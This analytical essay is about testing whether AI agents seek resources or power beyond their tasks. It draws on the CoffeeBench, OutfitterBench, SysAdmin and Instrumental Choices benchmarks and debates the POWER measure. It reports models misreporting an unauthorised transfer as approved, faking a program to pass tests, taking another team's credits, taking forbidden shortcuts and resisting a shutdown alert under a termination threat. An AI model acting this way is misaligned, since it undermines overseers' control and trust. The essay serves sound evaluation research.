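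A resource's worth can also depend on other businesses. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), two farms, two roasters and two retailers trade for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. A roaster can buy a single capacity upgrade, which pays only if the roaster buys it early enough and can sell the extra coffee. Whether it pays therefore depends on how many beans the farms supply, what the retailers order and what the rival roaster does. Using the same model for the other firms in every test makes comparisons fairer, but any worth measured for the upgrade would apply only to that set of trading partners.

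Sugiura and colleagues include two simple baselines. A roaster that does nothing loses $2,806, and one that follows fixed rules for buying, pricing and clearing old stock earns $3,163 on average. Of the eight language models, five did better than the rule-following roaster, led by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with $15,925, and three did worse.

A tester could run the fixed rules with and without the upgrade, but the rule-based roaster's income varied widely, with a standard deviation of $3,475 over three runs. If that is typical, detecting a $500 gain from the upgrade would take nearly 400 independent runs with it and as many without it, and language models would have to operate the other five firms in every run.

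### What a fixed rule shows about accumulation

*OutfitterBench* shows accumulation in more detail because it records what each agent spent on equipment. Agents rent out camping gear for 200 days and choose what to buy from 46 products. The fixed rule, Calendar, stocks only twelve of them, aims for two to ten units of each, and never changes its prices. It accepts a booking if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and the equipment is expected to be available on those dates. It keeps 500 yuan in reserve and buys nothing in the last thirty days.

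GPT 6.1 Sol was the only one of the seven language models to beat Calendar in both simulated worlds. The table gives averages over the two worlds for some of the agents. Net spending on equipment is what the agent paid for equipment, minus what it got back by selling some and the final value of what it kept.

| Agent | Value created (yuan) | Net spending on equipment (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,557 | 1,124 |
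| Calendar | 1,120 | 773 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 736 | 1,128 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 636 | 1,317 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 2,190 |

DeepSeek spent nearly three times as much on equipment as Calendar and lost money, while Calendar did much better. The demands of the job therefore don't explain DeepSeek's purchases, but the purchases don't establish a desire for equipment either. Poor scheduling could account for much of the loss, because DeepSeek repeatedly promised customers gear that was still being cleaned and paid them an average of over 1,300 yuan per season in compensation.

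Sol also spent more than Calendar and created more than twice as much value, so the comparison can't show that buying more than Calendar is a mistake. The extra equipment may not be the reason for Sol's higher value, because Sol also set prices and chose bookings differently. MiMo spent almost exactly as much as Sol but created less than a third as much value.

A tester could estimate what more equipment is worth by running Calendar again with higher stock targets and its other rules unchanged. The result would hold for a shop run by Calendar's rules, but a better manager might profit from a tent that Calendar would leave unused.

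The simulation also caps the total purchase cost of the equipment a shop owns or has on order at about 2,142 yuan, however much cash the shop earns. On average over the season, each language model used between 89% and 98% of this limit. Near the limit, an agent often has to sell something before it can buy anything else, so the simulation mainly tests which equipment an agent chooses. It can't show which models would have kept buying without the limit.

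One of the benchmark's diagnostics isolates a small change in available capacity. Agents can limit how many units of a product they rent to walk-in customers. On 40 days of each run, the researchers copied the state of the shop, raised one such limit by one unit, and served the same customers again. They counted a gain only if the extra rental left enough equipment for existing bookings. At least one such increase would have helped GPT 6 Luna on 31% of the days and Sol on 12.5%.

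A tester could use the same method to value a resource by adding one tent to the copied shop instead of raising a limit. But the researchers reran only one day's walk-in rentals, so the gains can't be added up to get a season's profit. A tent rented out today may be unavailable when a better customer arrives tomorrow, and an agent with an extra tent might accept different bookings for the rest of the season. To include those effects, the tester would have to run the agent from both copies to the end of the season many times.

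## Comparing an agent's behaviour with the computed worth

After estimating what a resource is worth in a sandbox, a tester compares that estimate with what the agent did. The tester needs a record of everything the agent acquired and the worth of each acquisition, both for the assigned task and for each goal on a wider list.

The record of an agent's behaviour should come from the state of the sandbox, because the agent's own report can be wrong. In the simulated workplaces of *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that Gemini Flash had described a transfer as "finance-approved" when nobody had authorised it.

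### Reading an acquisition

| | It pays for other goals on the list | It doesn't pay for other goals |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for the assigned task | Ordinary competence explains it. The agent may also want the resource for something else, but this acquisition is no evidence of that. | Ordinary competence explains it. |
| It doesn't pay for the task | It needs explaining. The agent may have another goal, expect more work later, or be mistaken. | It is probably an error or a habit, unless the agent values the resource for its own sake. |

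The tester should value each part of a large acquisition separately. Suppose sorting the invoices takes 40 more credits than the account holds, and the agent draws 300 from the shared pool. The draw as a whole is useful for the task, since the job would fail without it, but the last 260 credits add nothing to the job. Those 260 belong in the lower left cell if the sandbox accepts credits for other services, and in the lower right cell if it doesn't.

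### Regret

Regret is the value an agent loses compared with a planner that solves the sandbox for the same goal. If π is the agent's policy and $V^\pi_R$ is what it collects on average, then

$$V^*_R(s_0)-V^\pi_R(s_0)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(V^*_R(s_t)-Q^*_R(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the agent's action at step $t$. The right-hand side splits the total into a loss for each decision, calculated as if the agent acted optimally afterwards. An agent loses 1 at a decision where it takes a resource with a $W_R$ of −1, and at least 3 where it passes over one with a $W_R$ of 3.

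Splitting the regret matters because most of it may have nothing to do with resources. Suppose the planner makes 50, the agent makes 41, and there is no discounting. The agent might have lost 1 by buying credits it never used and 8 by leaving the largest batch of invoices until last. Someone who saw only the total regret of 9 might attribute all of it to the credits.

A tester can repeat the calculation for each goal on the list, using the same recorded actions. If buying the credits loses 1 for the assigned job of sorting invoices but nothing for jobs that need heavy computing, the purchase fits those jobs better. That is a reason to look further, but if the list is long enough, almost any purchase will fit some goal on it.

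Regret also can't reveal hoarding that doesn't lower the agent's return. If drawing the 260 spare credits carries no penalty and the agent has time left over, drawing them is worth the same as leaving them, so the agent's regret is zero either way. A small penalty per credit drawn turns each unneeded one into a measurable loss.

### Changing the worth

A tester can also change how much the resource is worth and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. The tester must be sure which version of the sandbox makes the resource worth more, but doesn't need an exact optimum. The resource's worth for the task and its worth for other goals should be changed separately.

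In the invoice job, the account can either cover the work or fall short, and the credits can either work only in the invoice software or buy other services too. Suppose two agents draw on the pool at these rates:

| Version of the sandbox | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account covers the job, credits work only for invoices | 2% | 2% |
| Account covers the job, credits buy other services | 2% | 30% |
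| Account falls short, credits work only for invoices | 60% | 60% |
| Account falls short, credits buy other services | 60% | 85% |

Both agents often fail to draw credits that the job needs, so neither plans perfectly. But only the second agent draws more when the credits become useful for something other than its job. An observer who ran only the third version could not tell the two agents apart.

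Raising the price of credits shows how strong such a response is. If the credits are worth at most 5 for the job and an agent keeps buying them until the price reaches 8, the job alone doesn't explain its behaviour.

### SysAdmin and the minimum a task requires

Two benchmarks from 2026 use different standards for when an acquisition is suspicious. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tests whether an agent went beyond the minimum its task required. Seven language models each acted as the administrator of a simulated Linux computer. In each run, a model received ten tasks one after another, on the same machine and in the same conversation, and could see the names of all ten from the start.

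Azarm and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for actions that a task didn't strictly require, such as hoarding resources, gaining unneeded access or hiding commands. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. The reviewers also agreed with every unflagged case they sampled, so the researchers assumed that the judge had missed none. Corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54%. When the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can at least recognise blatant cases.

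The minimum is a simple standard, but a good planner often takes more. Suppose the invoices need 100 credits in four runs out of five and 140 in the fifth, and the agent can't tell in advance which. Reserving the extra 40 costs 2. Running out costs 30, so the reserve saves 6 per run on average, and a good planner reserves the extra 40 every time. A judge who used only what each run turned out to need would flag four runs in five as taking too much.

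Azarm and colleagues designed their tasks so that seeking power would bring an advantage without being necessary, but they didn't calculate the advantage. In one example, an agent adds its own key to the administrator's login file while setting up remote access. If the agent has administrator access throughout the run, the key is worth nothing during that run. If access ended after each task, the key might help with the remaining tasks. The tester would therefore compute the key's worth for both the current task and the whole run.

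These figures would help interpret the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started on the next task in the queue before anyone assigned it, guessing the requirements from the name. A planner would gain little by starting early, since it was about to receive the task and its instructions anyway. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's flagged behaviour to hallucination, but their correction lowers most models' rates by just under half a percentage point, so it doesn't remove errors that are concentrated in one model.

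Grok 4 Fast's score of zero is equally hard to interpret. It usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed only 31% to 43% of tasks, depending on the condition. It may have been restrained, or it may have stopped before extra access would have helped.

The most informative observation is that Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair failed tasks much more often when its instructions warned that it would be terminated if fewer than 70% of its tests passed. It also said that it wanted to get above 70%. The increase is evidence that Opus wanted to keep running, because the threat made each extra pass worth more to an agent with that goal. The repairs alone would not be evidence of this, since they also serve the assigned work. The increase could also mean that the model took the threshold as an instruction.

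To compute worth for the assigned task, the tester must also specify exactly what the task is. When GPT-5 mini couldn't compile a database program, it made a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. The fake is an efficient solution if the goal is to pass the tests, but worthless if the goal is a working database. Azarm and colleagues recorded such cases separately from power-seeking.

### Instrumental Choices and a shortcut that can be made useless

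Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues fixed one shortcut per task in advance and varied the conditions around it. They ran ten models on seven tasks under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the sandbox to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After two manual corrections, they counted 86 runs (5.1%) in which it had. The table gives the counts implied by the differences they report between conditions.

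| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vaguely worded rule | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Making the shortcut useless while holding permission fixed reduced its use from 17 runs to 1. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate to 15.7 points above the rate in the first row.

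The overall figure of 5.1% includes conditions that permitted the shortcut, which account for 18 of the 86 cases, so it does not measure how often the models disobeyed. It also combines models that behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

The benchmark treats usefulness as a switch, whereas a computed worth would say how useful the shortcut is in each condition. Let $v$ be the value of finishing the task. Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances of finishing by the official route and by the shortcut, and let $c_o$ and $c_s$ be the effort each takes. Leaving aside any penalty for breaking the rule, the shortcut's worth compared with the official route is

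$$(q\,v-c_s)-(p\,v-c_o)=(q-p)\,v+(c_o-c_s).$$

When the official route was open, agents finished the task in 98.9% of valid runs, nearly always by that route. If the shortcut is about as reliable, $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal, and the shortcut is worth only the effort it saves. Raising the stakes increases $v$, but this barely changes the shortcut's worth, so a planner wouldn't change its behaviour. The models didn't either, with 4 cases in 210 at both levels of stakes.

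Blocking the official route reduces $p$ to zero, so the best alternative to the shortcut is to give up. The shortcut is then worth $qv-c_s$, which grows with the stakes. None of the eight conditions combined critical stakes with a blocked route. That combination would test whether models ignore stakes altogether or only when a planner would.

The blocked condition also gives the best evidence of restraint. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service from running out of credits, but the permitted measures left it 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GPT-5.5 gave up the whole value of the task, which is much stronger evidence of restraint than an agent leaving alone a pool of resources that was worth nothing to it.

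GLM-5.1 broke the rule, but it took exactly the number of credits the job was short. If the other team had thousands of credits to spare and the sandbox offered other uses for them, the number an agent moved would help show whether it was taking them only for the job.

### Belief and skill

So far the planner has known everything about the sandbox, which the agent usually doesn't. To take this into account, the tester can give the planner the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks it may be in any of several versions of the sandbox, and gives version $m$ a probability of $b(m)$. If it will find out which one it is in right after choosing, the worth of taking the resource instead of leaving it is

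$$W^b_R=\sum_m b(m)\,\bigl[Q^*_{R,m}(\text{take})-Q^*_{R,m}(\text{leave})\bigr].$$

If the agent learns more slowly, the planner also has to keep track of how its beliefs change.

For example, suppose extra credits cost 2, and a job worth 10 will fail without them if the invoices are scanned images. The credits are then worth 8 if the invoices are scanned and −2 if they are plain text. An agent that gives scanned images a probability of $b$ should value the credits at $10b-2$, and buy them only if $b$ is above 0.2. If the invoices are scanned but the agent's $b$ is 0.1, it will not buy the credits. Its regret is 8 compared with a fully informed planner, but zero compared with a planner that shares its beliefs.

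The tester has to find out what the agent believes without using the purchase as evidence. An agent that buys credits for plain-text invoices may have expected scans, or it may like having credits. The tester can ask the agent for a forecast before offering the credits, or tell it what the credits can do. Even then, an agent may not use what it knows, as with the model that solved planning problems on paper but failed them in a simulated workplace.

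In one SysAdmin case, beliefs could account for most of the behaviour. The opening instructions gave each model a code that would identify a genuine security alert, and each model later received an alert with that code and an order to stop work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time. It reasoned that the alert had arrived as a user's message, so someone might have stolen the code. Azarm and colleagues could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, so every genuine alert arrived as a user's message.

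If obeying a false alert loses $v$ and ignoring a genuine one loses $4v$, a planner should refuse to obey when it estimates the chance of a false alert at above 80%. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would also refuse. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to send the alert through a channel the model treats as reliable.

Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER based on the best policies an agent knows, which serves the same purpose for a list of goals. On that measure, an agent's power rises whenever it learns something useful, even if it acquires nothing else. A tester who calculates the baseline at the start of a run may therefore have to update it after the agent reads the documentation.

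The comparison should also adjust for the agent's limited skill. Suppose a fully informed planner makes 100 over a season, a planner with the agent's beliefs makes 88, and one with the same beliefs that looks only two steps ahead makes 80. The agent makes 71. Missing knowledge then accounts for 12 of the 29 points of regret, and short planning for another 8. A tester should look for other goals in the remaining 9, although these could also come from simple mistakes. The split could differ if the tester restricted the planner's foresight before its knowledge.

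Struggling agents may also acquire things because they try more things. In SysAdmin, the rate of flagged behaviour was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared attempts at the same task. Extra access may be worth more to an agent that is stuck, so the tester should calculate the worth of that access from the agent's state at the time, not from its state at the start of the task.

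Habit is another possible cause. System administrators often run commands with full privileges when they don't need to, and a model may have learned to do the same. Azarm and colleagues told their judge not to flag this where it was standard practice. A tester can check for habit by changing the resource's worth but not the task's appearance, as long as the agent has enough information to notice the change. An agent acting from habit will behave as before. The tester can also change the task's appearance and keep the resource's worth fixed. This second check exposed the models that waited when investing in coloured balls but not when writing scripts.

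### Suspecting a test

An agent that suspects a test has a reason to leave a resource it would otherwise gain from taking. If spare credits are worth 3 and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is watching and will impose a loss of 20, taking them has an expected value of 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1. The agent will therefore leave them, just as an agent with no interest in spare credits would.

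Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in 11 of their 1,680 runs. The model took no shortcut in ten of these, but 95% of all runs had no shortcut, so about ten would be expected anyway. A search of transcripts also can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

Models were no more restrained in either benchmark when told about oversight. In *Instrumental Choices*, the count was about the same with monitoring (6) as without it (4). In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 2.14% of tasks when the instructions said someone would review the work for shortcuts, and 1.50% otherwise. Rates this low can hardly fall further, so the blocked condition, where 37 of 210 runs involved the shortcut, would be a better test of monitoring.

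### Usefulness and pursuit

A tester can use POWER to compute how much an acquisition would help an agent, and then observe what the agent does. One can also use it to predict that trained systems will seek power, and critics have mostly attacked this second use.

Thorstad argues that fears of catastrophe rest on three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He illustrates the gap between the first two with a bank robbery, which he would refuse to commit even though the money would be useful. A tester who compares an agent's behaviour with POWER needs to assume only the first claim, because the test checks whether the second is true of that agent.

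The third claim is about degree, which a test can also partly measure. An agent that forgoes a resource worth 3 to avoid breaking a rule gives that rule a weight of at least 3, if it understood what the resource could do. The tester can raise the resource's worth until the agent breaks the rule. However, results from small sandboxes are weak evidence of what an agent would do with the chance to control a country.

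Thorstad then makes three objections to the power-seeking theorems. The first is that Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown don't establish that an agent would want to disempower anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Gallow's point that disempowering humans might even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is an objection to the forecast, but in a given sandbox a tester can compute whether an agent gains or loses POWER when others lose theirs.

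The second objection also affects the computed worth. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and rewards are random and independent, a very patient agent would prefer it to the room with two states for 100 goals in every 102. If defenders of the theorems accept this, they must also accept that developers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states alike, they give up the state counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

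This is the lamp-colour problem again. Drawing a separate reward for every state gives Dreamland a very high POWER, while using a list of realistic tasks does not. Tarsney's proof that some positions can't be ranked without information about the agent's goals limits the measure in a similar way. In both cases, the tester has to justify the choice of goals.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how the agent will behave. Someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her may value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions reduces the share of rearrangements in which helping is the best action from a half to a quarter, without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks the same holds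 for an AI system that is reasonably good at learning values.

This is a strong objection to a forecast based on counting rearrangements. It doesn't affect the claim that a pool of credits would help with seven of the ten tasks on a list, because that claim doesn't imply that the agent has any of those tasks as a goal.

Thorstad's positive case for optimism is weaker. It relies partly on conversations in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours as a way to cure cancer faster. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed 83 cases in which an agent clearly took the shortcut for the sake of its task, and in 69 of them it had opened the relevant policy first. The agent may not have understood the policy, and these infractions were minor compared with the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. Still, a model's stated principles are poor evidence of what it will do when its task is blocked.

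### Turner's warning and retargetable training

Turner has also cautioned against the forecast. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the theory, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. A similar note, now at the top of Stavrianos's article on POWER in games, compares a reward signal to a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the system. On this view, a trained agent needn't want the reward, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't predict what trained systems will do.

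The computed worth is still a valid standard of comparison despite this warning, because the tester uses a reward function only to score outcomes. An agent can lose value on the invoice job even if nothing in it represents that job as a goal. But a tester who knows what reward developers used in training can't assume that the agent's goal is to maximise it, and so can't treat the worth of credits under that reward as their worth to the agent.

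In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli had already tried to make the forecast more realistic. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces behaviour. In the simplest case, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement of its settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. Even a procedure that chooses an outcome at random is retargetable if the second set is larger, but one that always chooses the same outcome from the first set is not.

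The main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. The reward in this example depends only on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't redirect it to other rooms. An algorithm that explores well enough to reach the next three rooms will find a sword there. If its player stays in the first room when keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values makes the player leave to get the sword.

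Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, and speculate that advanced methods will produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. This addresses the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's third objection, because "most" still gives every rearrangement of the settings equal weight. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build such agents and don't apply to decision-making that isn't retargetable.

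A tester can also measure retargetability by giving the agent each job on the list in turn and comparing what it acquires with what that job makes worth acquiring. An agent that draws 40 credits when a job needs 40 and none when a job needs none is pursuing the jobs it receives. If an agent draws 300 credits every time, no single job explains its behaviour, and the tester can look for a habit, a mistaken belief or a goal that stays the same from job to job.
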